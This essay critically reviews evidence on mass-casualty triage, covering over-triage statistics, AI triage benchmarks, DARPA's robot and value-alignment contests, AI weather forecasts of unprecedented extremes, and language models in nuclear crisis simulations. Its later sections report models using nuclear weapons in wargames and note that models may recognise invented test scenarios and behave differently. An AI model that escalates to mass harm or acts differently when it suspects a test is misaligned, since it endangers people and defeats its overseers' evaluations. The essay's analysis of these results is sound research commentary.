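| Guildford, 1974 | 22 | 2 | 8% | 0 |
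| Craigavon, 1970s | 113 | 29 | 20% | 5 (4%) |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 52 | 31 | 37% | 5 (10%) |
| Tower of London, 1974 | 10 | 9 | 47% | 1 (10%) |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 14 | 47 | 56%* | 4 (29%) |
| Birmingham, 1974 | 9 | 12 | 57% | 2 (22%) |
| Bologna, 1980 | 48 | 133 | 73.5% | 11 (23%) |
| Cu Chi, 1969 | 3 | 9 | 75% | 1 (33%) |
| Old Bailey, 1973 | 4 | 15 | 79% | 1 (25%) |
| Beirut, 1983 | 19 | 77 | 80% | 7 (37%) |

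*The counts in this row give 77%. Using that figure would raise the correlation slightly, to 0.94.

Squaring 0.92 gives 0.85, almost exactly the 1988 result, and eight of the ten rows describe bombings from before 1988. The later paper therefore relies mostly on the same evidence and shouldn't count as a replication.

Over-triage could plausibly cause deaths by delaying care for the critically injured. In Beirut, responders sent 96 people for immediate care, of whom 19 were critically injured. A surgeon would have to find those 19 before treating them, and a patient could die in the meantime. Frykberg concludes that the relationship between over-triage and mortality "confirms" that over-triage can cause preventable deaths.

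Beirut was different in other ways, though. The truck bomb brought down a four-storey building and killed the battalion's doctor, snipers fired on the rescuers, and the nearest secure hospitals were in other countries. Six of the seven deaths were among people who waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment, while only one of the 65 people rescued early died. Because there was so little medical care nearby, all the survivors had to be evacuated, which made over-triage high regardless of the triage officers' decisions. The isolation could have caused both the over-triage and the deaths, and Frykberg acknowledges that accurate triage matters less in such places. Cu Chi, an American base in Vietnam, was also isolated.

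Isolation can't be the whole explanation, because dropping Beirut and Cu Chi from the table lowers the correlation only to 0.90. Building collapse is another possible explanation. It occurred in Bologna, Buenos Aires and Oklahoma City as well as Beirut, and Frykberg considers it the most important influence on how many people die.

The table's definition of over-triage is also a problem. For Bologna and Oklahoma City, it counts every survivor admitted to hospital who was not critically injured as over-triaged (181 − 48 and 83 − 52). A patient kept overnight for observation therefore raises the over-triage rate, even if the responder at the scene correctly gave them a green tag.

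The statistical problem is worse. The number of critically injured people, C, appears in the denominator of both rates:

- over-triage = non-critical people sent to immediate care ÷ (non-critical people sent to immediate care + C)
- critical mortality = deaths ÷ C

Suppose 100 people go to immediate care after an explosion, and five die. One investigator uses a strict definition and counts 20 of them as critically injured, so over-triage is 80% and critical mortality is 25%. Another uses a looser definition and counts 50, so over-triage is 50% and critical mortality is 10%. Plotted on one graph, these results would appear to show that over-triage increases mortality, even though the triage and the deaths were the same in both.

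Something like this may have happened in the real data. The share of survivors counted as critically injured ranges from 2.5% at the Old Bailey to 34% at Guildford. Guildford and Craigavon have the highest shares and the lowest rates of both over-triage and death. The bombs may have differed that much, or the doctors writing the reports may have used different thresholds for critical injury.

Dividing deaths by all the survivors of the blast reduces the problem, because C drops out of the death rate. The correlation with over-triage then falls from 0.92 to 0.63. Frykberg would object that most survivors have minor injuries and were never going to die, so the overall death rate reflects how many people with cuts and bruises turned up. That's a fair objection, so neither death rate is a clean measure of the quality of care.

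The correlation is also fragile, since several of the rates depend on a single death. If the one critically injured patient who died after the Old Bailey bombing had lived, the original correlation of 0.92 would again have fallen to 0.63. The Cu Chi row is uncertain because Frykberg's text reports three deaths among the wounded evacuated from there, but his table lists only one.

Contrary evidence comes from London, where bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 56 people on 7 July 2005. Aylwin and colleagues found that responders had sent 55 people to hospital as priority cases and that 20 people were critically injured. If all 20 were among the 55, over-triage was about 64%. Three of the 20 died, a critical mortality of 15%, and the team concluded that critical mortality seemed unrelated to over-triage.

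The numbers don't really support that conclusion, but they don't contradict it either. A straight line through Frykberg's ten points predicts a critical mortality of about 24% at London's rate of over-triage, or roughly five deaths among 20 patients. London had three, a difference well within the range of chance. Kahn and colleagues add that the London study combined red and yellow patients into one priority group, so some of the apparent over-triage may have been correct yellow tags. They also note that the study had detailed triage and outcome data from only one hospital.

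The review of individual deaths is the better evidence from London. According to a summary by NEJM, the medical journal, one patient had massive bleeding in the torso, one went into cardiac arrest on the way to hospital, and one had a severe brain injury. The researchers judged none of the deaths preventable, even though the Royal London Hospital received 194 casualties, filled its resuscitation room within 15 minutes and lost all communication with the scene.

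Three cases are very few, and doctors reviewing deaths after a disaster may be inclined to judge them unpreventable. But reviewers can at least check whether a particular patient died while surgeons were busy with someone who could have waited. Similar reviews of the 37 deaths in Frykberg's table would be much better evidence about over-triage than the correlation is.

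## How AI triage systems are being evaluated

AI systems for mass-casualty triage are too new to have a record like the one from the California train crash. Developers test them on written cases and hospital records, enter them in DARPA contests, and check whether medics would trust them with a hard decision.

### Written cases with START's answers

Researchers can test a language model on triage by giving it a description of a casualty and asking it to name a category. These tests need many cases, but disasters leave few usable records, so *Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to write the cases.

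1. The software asks the model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for a patient with a particular tag, such as red. The model returns the tag, a set of vital signs and a short description.
2. A program applies START to the vital signs and discards the case if the result differs from the tag.
3. Further automatic checks remove impossible patients, such as someone who can walk but has no pulse at the wrist, and descriptions that contradict the vital signs.

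The team repeated this until it had 500 cases of each colour. The correct answer is always START's output, so a model would lose a mark for giving the driver with the hidden bleed a red tag. A high score is at best evidence that the model follows START.

The team tested six models on these cases and on 54 adult cases that other researchers had collected by hand from START training materials.

| Model | Released | Correct, 54 hand-collected cases | Correct, synthetic cases with the same mix of tags |
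|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 29% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 57% | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 64% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 72% | 85% |

Newer models have replaced all six, so these scores are more useful for judging the test than for judging current AI.

Hagiwara and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the two columns and conclude that synthetic cases can substitute for hand-collected ones. Most of that correlation comes from Mistral 7B, which did badly on both. Among the other five models, the correlation is about 0.55. The best-scoring model also differs between the two sets, although GPT-4's lead over Claude Opus 4 on the hand-collected set is only about three cases.

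The synthetic cases also seem easier, since four of the six models scored 13 to 28 percentage points higher on them. A likely reason is that each synthetic description has to match a set of vital signs that determines the tag. The wording is also more uniform, with about 187 different words in a set of 54 cases, compared with 310 in the hand-collected set. Three doctors who compared 20 pairs of cases couldn't tell which were synthetic, but that doesn't show that the synthetic cases are equally hard.

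A bigger problem is that the prompt doesn't mention START. It describes a bomb at a football stadium and defines the categories by how long patients can wait. "Immediate", for example, means needing medical attention within 60 minutes to survive. The frightened teenager with the broken ankle doesn't fit that definition, but under START the teenager's fast breathing means a red tag, the immediate category. A model that followed the prompt sensibly would therefore be marked wrong on this case. Some errors may come from obeying the prompt, so the scores are weak evidence even of adherence to START.

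Putting START's five checks in the prompt would fix this. The test would then mainly measure whether a model can pick out the relevant facts from a description, since the program that checks the cases already applies START to the vital signs without error. That skill could still be useful if responders are radioing in hurried reports.

Scores also depend on the mix of casualties, as they do with trauma registries. When the team used equal numbers of patients in each triage colour, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 85% to 78% and GPT-4's from 85% to 81%. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that their patients are unconnected, whereas real casualties share a scene that changes over time. No case includes an ambulance, a hospital or another waiting patient, so the benchmark can't provide evidence that using a model for triage benefits patients. A model could also easily identify such a prompt as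 a test.

### Hospital records with the blood tests removed

*LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman, 2025) uses data from real patients. Its software uses information from a patient's first hour in an emergency department to predict whether the patient will go to intensive care within 24 hours or die in hospital. One version of the data includes five blood tests. The "MCI-like" version, meant to simulate a mass-casualty incident, omits them and keeps age, vital signs, main complaint and simple observations. Language models helped clean the data, but four conventional statistical models made the predictions.

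| Model | AUC with blood tests | AUC without |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| XGBoost | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| LightGBM | 0.39 | 0.79 |

Every model did better with less information, and with the blood tests two of them did worse than random guessing. Sebastian and colleagues suspect that the early blood tests were noisy. But in another of their analyses, adding blood tests to the vital signs and observations raised the random forest's AUC from 0.76 to 0.82. Chance is probably the main explanation, because the published results cover only 222 visits by 64 patients, and the team tested the models on just 30% of the patients. The researchers plan to use the full database, which should make the results more stable.

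More data wouldn't make the benchmark resemble a disaster, though. The average patient was 61, and the "MCI-like" version removes inputs such as potassium readings without adding blast injuries or many patients waiting at once. It also keeps the urgency level that the emergency department assigned at triage, which was among the most influential inputs. At a disaster scene, nobody has assigned that level yet, and the AI is supposed to assign it. The benchmark can provide some evidence of how well AI triage agrees with a reference standard, mainly intensive care, for ordinary emergency patients, but very little evidence about disasters.

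A much larger test of everyday triage shows how an average can hide the most dangerous errors. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a language-model tool, one with extra triage rules, on 10,030 emergency department cases. Both versions assigned each case a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

| | Without extra rules | With extra rules |
|---|---|---|
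| Exactly right | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage, all patients | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Under-triage, level 1 patients | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Same level when repeated | 85% | 100% |

The better tool under-triaged about one patient in eight overall, but two-thirds of the most urgent ones. Nearly all of these errors were by a single level, which matters less if level 2 patients are also seen quickly, but that might not be possible after a bombing. The version with extra rules assigned each of 40 test cases the same level in all 20 runs, yet it was wrong more often on the large set. Consistency is a common argument for adding rules to an AI system, but a consistent tool can make the same mistake with every patient.

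### The DARPA Triage Challenge

In the DARPA Triage Challenge, drones and ground robots find casualties in staged disasters and assess them from a distance. After events in 2024 and 2025, the robot final ran from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes the last scenario, in which a tornado had just hit an outdoor market. There were 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, others slumped in cars or wandering around asking for help.

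DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* explains the scoring. The robots first went through four separate tests: finding casualties within 15 minutes, identifying the severely injured within five, describing injuries and alertness, and measuring heart and breathing rates. False alarms lowered the score in the first two. Teams that passed with their machines fully autonomous could then compete alongside human medics for the main prize, under these weights:

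| Weight | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| 20% | Share of severely injured casualties whom medics treat before they "expire" |
| 25% | Speed and accuracy of the machines in locating casualties before they expire |
| 25% | Speed and accuracy of the machines' first triage before casualties expire |
| 15% | Accuracy of evacuation priorities after assessment and treatment |
| 15% | Choosing the right casualties for the first evacuation vehicles |

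Teams got another 15 points if their machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario.

DARPA lists RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, as the winner of the $1.5 million grand prize, with DART second ($500,000). RoboScout used custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots from Boston Dynamics. Separate awards for the component tests went to two self-funded teams, UAS-DTU ($300,000) and Guardian Angel ($150,000).

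DART won the individual prizes for finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment, while RoboScout won only the one for vital signs. Yet DART, with the best robots at those three tasks, did not win once medics were involved. If that was more than luck, it's a good reason to test people and machines together instead of predicting their joint performance from the machine's accuracy alone.

DARPA describes the grand prize as an award for "most lives saved". The lives are those of simulated casualties with expiry times, and treating the severely injured in time accounts for only a fifth of the published score. In an invented example with 20 severely injured casualties, a team could win while reaching fewer of them:

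| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Severely injured treated in time | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Score on each of the other four measures | 60 | 80 |
| Weighted score | 66 | 76 |
| Autonomy bonus | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 91 |

If the weighted score is out of 100, the autonomy bonus adds as many points as treating another 75% of the severely injured. DARPA has reasonable grounds to reward autonomy, since radio links can fail and there may be nobody free to steer a robot at a disaster scene. But the bonus doesn't depend on what happens to the casualties.

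The expiry times have the same limitation as any scripted decline in an exercise, and none of the five measures compares the team with medics working alone. DARPA could make that comparison fairly easily by sending medics through similar scenarios with and without robots, in random order. This would still be a simulation, but nobody would really be injured, which avoids the main ethical objection to a triage trial. So far, the contest provides evidence of speed and of agreement with the organisers' answers, but not of benefit.

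The 2025 event gives some idea of how well results carry over from one scenario to another. Teams faced a crashed C-130 transport aircraft and a night ambush, with these scores from DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* for the five best teams overall:

| Team | Night ambush | Aircraft crash |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 | 267 |
| UAS-DTU | 278 | 109 |
| RoboScout | 247 | 383 |
| DART | 192 | 536 |
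| PRONTO | 162 | 321 |

DART came first by a wide margin at the crash but fourth in the ambush. UAS-DTU was sixth at the crash and finished one point behind the winner in the ambush. One run in each scenario isn't enough to tell luck from a real difference in ability, but a fire service choosing a robot based on the crash alone could easily have picked the wrong one for a night attack.

In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, RoboScout team member Gaus gives one reason to expect such failures: people are good at recognising unusual cases, but robots will miss anything that wasn't in their training data.

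### One team's results in the field

*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales et al., 2025) gives detailed results for Team Chiron, which came fourth of 11 in 2024. Chiron's robot had separate AI models for signs such as bleeding, breathing trouble and alertness. These often failed in the field, so the team added a Bayesian network, a model that uses known links between signs to estimate the ones a sensor has missed. For example, if the camera detects an amputated leg, the network assigns a higher probability to severe bleeding.

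The team had no suitable disaster data to train the network on, so three experts in emergency medicine described how the signs are related, and the engineers converted their descriptions into probabilities. The engineers gave a strong link, such as the one between amputation and bleeding, a probability of 0.8 to 0.95, and a moderate link 0.4 to 0.6.

The published test covers 20 casualties, played by volunteers and manikins, with nine findings to report for each.

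| | Robot alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported, of 180 | 55 (31%) | 171 (95%) |
| Correct findings, of 180 | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |
| Correct among those reported | 46% | 56% |
| Severe bleeding judged correctly, of 20 casualties | 6 | 12 |

In the abstract, the team describes the rise from 14% to 53% as an improvement in "overall triage accuracy", but they scored individual findings, not triage categories. Most of the gain came from answering more often. Wrong answers and blanks both scored zero, so filling in a blank could raise the score but never lower it. At a real scene, a wrong report of "no severe bleeding" could be worse than a blank, because a blank might prompt a medic to check.

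Some of the answers may also have been easy to guess. The network was right about head injuries for 15 of the 19 casualties it reported on, but the only options were "wound" and "normal". If most casualties had no head wound, a system that always answered "normal" might have done equally well. Reporting that baseline's accuracy would show how much the network improved on it.

Rusiecki and colleagues left out a third scenario, an aircraft crash, because of a hardware failure before the robot set off. The omission didn't distort Chiron's ranking. DARPA's final score for nearly every team matches the average of that team's two best runs, and Chiron would still have come fourth if all three runs had counted. But a rescue service can't discard a run in which the robot breaks down, so any estimate of how well the system would work in a disaster should include hardware failures.

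### The contest on trauma-centre data

DARPA also ran a contest without robots, in which software used data from real patients to predict who would need life-saving interventions. According to HSToday's *Teams Developing Datasets to Support DARPA Triage Challenge*, groups at the University of Maryland and the University of Pittsburgh were to supply vital signs and treatments recorded in the field, in helicopters and at trauma centres. DARPA's *Data Competition* states that the first event's data had more than 500 variables and followed patients until four hours after admission.

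DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care* reports that teams used over 6,000 cases to train their algorithms in the first two events, and describes three tasks for the 2026 final:

- From the first five minutes of care before hospital, predict which interventions the patient may need hours later.
- As more data arrive in hospital, predict which interventions the patient will need in the next 20 minutes.
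- Adjust the recommendations to the medical resources available.

A team called Disruptors won the $1 million first prize, and OCA-SENTINEL won $300,000 for second place. Under the evaluation plan from DARPA (2026), the organisers run each entry on patient data withheld from the teams, using computers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Teams can't adjust their software to the test patients, so the evaluation is better protected against overfitting than most of the registry studies of START and the sieves were.

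In 2025, teams had to make predictions from full records, from basic records and from vital signs alone. The leading team, MSAI, scored 25.9, 26.0 and 25.5, so it did almost as well with only vital signs. This is evidence that software might manage without laboratory results, and much better evidence than the 222-visit benchmark. But the vital signs came from continuous monitoring, which few casualties in the field would have.

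The best team's score of 26 is harder to judge. Two other teams, AID3D and Deep Breathe, each scored exactly 16.67 in all three runs, which suggests their software may have given a default answer regardless of the patient. If so, the best score was only about one and a half times that of software that ignored the data.

The contest measures agreement with the treatment patients received, so it has the same problems as any attempt to infer what patients needed from what they received. The resource task is the closest to mass-casualty triage, but it is also the task where the records are least useful for determining the right answer, because most of these patients didn't compete for the same surgeon. Someone has to decide separately which patients should have gone without one.

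### In the Moment: matching an AI to a medic

Trusted experts disagree on some triage decisions, so a benchmark has no agreed answer to use. DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), is meant for such decisions. Its designers took the idea from medical imaging, where radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. Researchers count an algorithm's outline as comparable to a human's if it falls within the spread of the experts' outlines.

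The comparison is imperfect because an organ has a real edge that each radiologist is trying to find, whereas two medics can agree on every fact about two patients and still disagree about whom to treat first.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for four attributes of decision-makers:

- merit focus: how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for what happened
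- affiliation focus: how far someone prioritises patients close to their own military unit
- personal safety: how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger
- search or stay: how far someone prefers looking for more patients to treating the current ones

A medic first works through a set of difficult scenarios. In a made-up example, a soldier from the medic's own unit has a serious leg wound, a stranger has a slightly worse one, and the medic can treat only one of them now. Researchers use the medic's choices across many such scenarios to score the medic on each attribute. They then select the AI settings closest to and furthest from those scores. The medic sees decisions from the matched AI, the mismatched AI and a baseline AI with no settings, and rates how much they trust each one.

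Changing an AI's settings can be as simple as changing its instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Kitware, describes a system that tells a language model which attribute to favour and how strongly. In their example, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are more serious, and the baseline model treats the thief first. When instructed to give high weight to moral desert, the same model treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

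The team measured how often each model chose the option closest to its target, across six attributes including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert.

| Model | No target | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 48.6% | 74.1% |

Kaleido-XXL, a model designed to assess which values are relevant to a choice, reached 82.6%. The test set was probably small, because every fairness score is a multiple of one-twelfth, as it would be with only 12 decisions.

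Almost all the baseline scores are exactly 50% because each attribute is tested with a high target and a low one. A model without instructions makes the same choice both times, so it normally matches one target and misses the other. To score 100%, a model would have to treat the thief first under one setting and second under the other. The score therefore measures how well people can steer the model, and a perfectly steerable model would follow a bad policy as closely as a good one.

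### Do agreement and trust matter if patients die?

McVay and colleagues tested the whole procedure with 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Participants tended to trust an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. When they had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they delegated to the matched AI 85% of the time.

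The two results can both be true, even though a correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. A forced choice records which AI someone prefers but not how much, so a medic who trusts one system only slightly more than another can pick it every time. Trust ratings also depend on things unrelated to alignment, such as how much a person trusts computers in general.

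The participants' attribute scores also predicted their behavior in a less constrained virtual-reality incident, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. This is evidence that the scenarios measure something more lasting than answers on one questionnaire.

None of this measures survival. If a medic tends to make poor decisions, an AI that copies those decisions will agree with the medic and may well earn the medic's trust, while patients die who could have lived. Of the four claims, the results address only agreement, with one person's preferences as the reference standard, and provide no evidence of benefit.

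The programme's defenders can reply that competence is a separate requirement. McVay and colleagues describe their goal as "AI beyond competence", for decisions with several right answers. On this view, developers first make sure that an AI knows how to treat a chest wound, then use alignment only for choices that medical knowledge leaves open. If two patients have the same injuries and chance of survival, survival statistics cannot determine which should go first, so it makes sense to ask whose values the AI should follow.

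The reply works for ties like that one, but many of the programme's choices aren't ties. In the thief example, one patient is more badly hurt, so the moral-desert setting may lead to an avoidable death. "Search or stay" is also partly a factual question. Suppose a man has an 80% chance of survival if a medic treats him for another five minutes and 60% if the medic leaves now. If the medic searches the next room, there is a 50% chance of finding a woman who is bleeding heavily, and treating her would raise her chance of survival from 10% to 70%.

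- Staying adds 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 expected survivors.
- Searching adds 0.50 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.30.

With these numbers, searching is better for anyone who wants to save the most lives. A medic who always stays may be underestimating how many people are in the next room, and a matched AI would copy that mistake as if it were a value. Real medics don't have the numbers, which is partly why they disagree. A competence test could catch the error, but it would need the survival evidence that triage researchers have struggled to produce for forty years.

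An AI could perfectly match a medic's affiliation focus, the tendency to favour their own unit, even when that preference is wrong. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another, so an AI that moved soldiers from the medic's unit ahead of more badly wounded strangers would break the rule. It might still do well in the trust test, since a medic with that preference would probably trust an AI that acts on it.

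The attribute is still worth measuring. Medics may favour people they know whether or not anyone studies the tendency, and a commander who can see it can train against it. An AI with an explicit setting is also easier to inspect than one that picked up the same bias from its training data. In 2022, DARPA planned for a separate group to provide legal and ethical expertise, and such a group could rule out some settings.

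The case for copying the preference into a machine is much weaker. One medic's loyalty affects the patients that medic can reach, but the same preference in a widely used system would affect every incident where people rely on it. A safer design would let medics choose only among options that had already passed a medical and legal check, and would not let them adjust how the AI treats affiliation.

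## Testing AI on storms, wars and other events outside its experience

An AI triage system may be used in a real disaster without having been trained on data from one. Weather researchers can test for this problem directly by removing the worst storms from a model's training data, retraining it and checking how well it forecasts those storms. No such records exist for nuclear war, so researchers study how AI would advise a government in one by testing language models in invented crises. The models may detect that a crisis is invented and behave differently as a result.

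### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead and then uses its own prediction to go further. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The team made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

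- all the data
- the data without any moment when the pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removes most tropical cyclones of Category 3 or stronger
- a set of the same size as that one, but with the strong storms kept and other weather removed at random
- the data without strong storms in the western Pacific
- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic

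They trained five copies of the model on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and in all 20 it fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The models trained on strong storms forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The models trained without strong storms failed. In their forecasts, strengthening slowed near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980. If a storm was already stronger than anything in the training data when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, none of these models' forecasts predicted Category 5, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. This is the weather equivalent of under-triage, since people in the storm's path would prepare for a moderate hurricane.

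The third training set also left out 25% of the data, but it removed other weather instead of strong storms. Models trained on it did about as well as those trained on all the data, so the models without strong storms did not fail simply because they had less data. The failure also did not show up in standard scores. Models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, the paths of the Category 5 storms and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms.

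Keeping strong storms from other oceans in the training data helped a lot. Models trained without strong storms from the western Pacific still forecast that all the test storms there would strengthen, and they matched the fully trained models on 3 of 13. This is better evidence than the similar result for the North Atlantic, because the western Pacific supplied about half of the strong storms and the North Atlantic only about 9%. Every training set also included winter storms from outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressures, but these didn't help. They get their energy in a different way, so the model apparently needed examples of the same kind of storm.

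The test is harsher than most real forecasting because it requires a model to extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5. A model in actual use has trained on many Category 5 storms and has to extrapolate only a little to forecast a record one. FourCastNet is also an early model, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it takes little compute to train. They expected newer models to fail too, because those learn in much the same way, but they didn't test any.

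### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared newer AI models with physics-based forecasts, which solve equations for the movement of air, on weather that broke local records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting each place and time separately. Most of the AI models beat the leading European physics model on ordinary temperatures, but the physics model beat all of them on the records. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts for each place were capped.

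Those AI models each gave a single forecast, close to the average of what might happen, which makes the comparison less fair than it looks. Suppose a town's record is 40°C, and tomorrow has an 80% chance of 38°C and a 20% chance of 43°C. The best forecast of the average is 39°C. Over many such days, this forecast would be 4°C too low whenever the record was broken, even though it gave the average correctly. A constant forecast of 43°C would be exactly right on those days and 5°C too high on all the others. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran a second test on cases where the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record, and the physics model still did better.

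A better solution is to ask for probabilities and score the forecasts for every day, including days without a record. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record is set, 0 if not), averaged over all days, so lower is better. In the town above, a forecaster who always gives a record a 20% chance scores 0.16, one who always rules it out scores 0.20, and one who always predicts it scores 0.80.

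Scores of this kind reversed the result. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI systems against the European centre's physics-based model, each producing many possible forecasts, on records set in 2022. The AI systems did better on heat and cold at almost every range from two to ten days ahead. Their advantage grew for more extreme heat records, partly because the physics model predicted too many of them, but shrank for more extreme wind records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found AI ahead on record heat in every region examined, and weather station readings confirmed the result.

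Weather researchers have a reference-standard problem too. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the dataset treated as the true weather could reverse the ranking of models.

These results don't show that the newer systems would pass the withheld-storm test, because nobody removed the extremes before training them. A model trained on the whole world may also have learned from places where a local record is ordinary. For example, a temperature that has never occurred in Brussels occurs often in Seville. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this possibility for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which one of the AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study predicted well.

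AI now leads in forecasting where cyclones go but has had more trouble forecasting their strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's FGN model forecast the path better than the European physics model for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. That fits the earlier experiment, in which removing strong storms ruined forecasts of strength but did not affect forecasts of path. The weakness may be fixable. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a model that also trained on a database of past cyclones had an advantage of a day or more over leading operational models in forecasting path, strength and size.

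### Could triage researchers withhold the worst cases?

The withheld-storm test works because strong cyclones form every year, satellites and instruments record them, and a forecast doesn't change the storm. The last condition matters most for triage, because a patient's tag can affect the treatment and survival that researchers later use to judge the tag.

Researchers could still run a limited version of this test on a trauma registry. Blasts and shootings injured 582 of the 195,709 adults in Malik and colleagues' study. Researchers could retrain a machine-learning model like Xu and colleagues' without those 582 patients and test it on them. They could then compare it with a model trained without 582 other patients, as the storm team did with its third training set. Only about 66 of the blast and shooting patients would need immediate care if the share were the same as in the whole registry,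 though it is probably higher for gunshots. The test would show whether a model trained on falls and car crashes could recognise a dangerous blast injury. It wouldn't work for START, which has no training data to remove.

Researchers would have to choose the excluded patients before seeing any results. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) took this precaution with an AI model that generates rainstorms. It fixed the ranking of storms and the exclusion rule in advance so that nobody could tune the model to the withheld storms.

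Researchers can hold back one type of injury from a registry and use it as a test. They can't do the same for a disaster, because the registry's patients rarely faced a shortage of surgeons. The closest substitute might be nights when several badly injured people reached one hospital at once.

### Language models in nuclear crises

No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no real case to withhold from a model's training and use as a test. They invent a crisis, ask language models to lead or advise the countries in it, and count how often the models escalate. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found that all five models tested escalated in some form and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons in the simulation.

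In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
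| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%* |

*Both cases came from a feature of the game that sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one, to imitate accidents.

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the gap between 86% and 64% is only three sides and could easily be chance. A deadline seems to have made a difference, since GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons on one of six sides without a deadline and on all eight with one. If the games were independent, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. But the deadline games also had different stories, which may explain the difference instead. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

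League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from their own game about a border dispute. The AI players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only once the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause more escalation than anything in the models, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell. (They also cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. In Payne's main results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals.)

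Two larger studies suggest that results depend heavily on how the test is designed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. On questions about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and to use them in under 2%. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which a nuclear launch always wins and the other side can't retaliate. Five launched nearly every time.

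GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies.

| Test | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne's games without a deadline | 17% of sides played |
| Payne's games with a deadline | 100% of sides played |
| Touchent's board game | 100% of runs in English |

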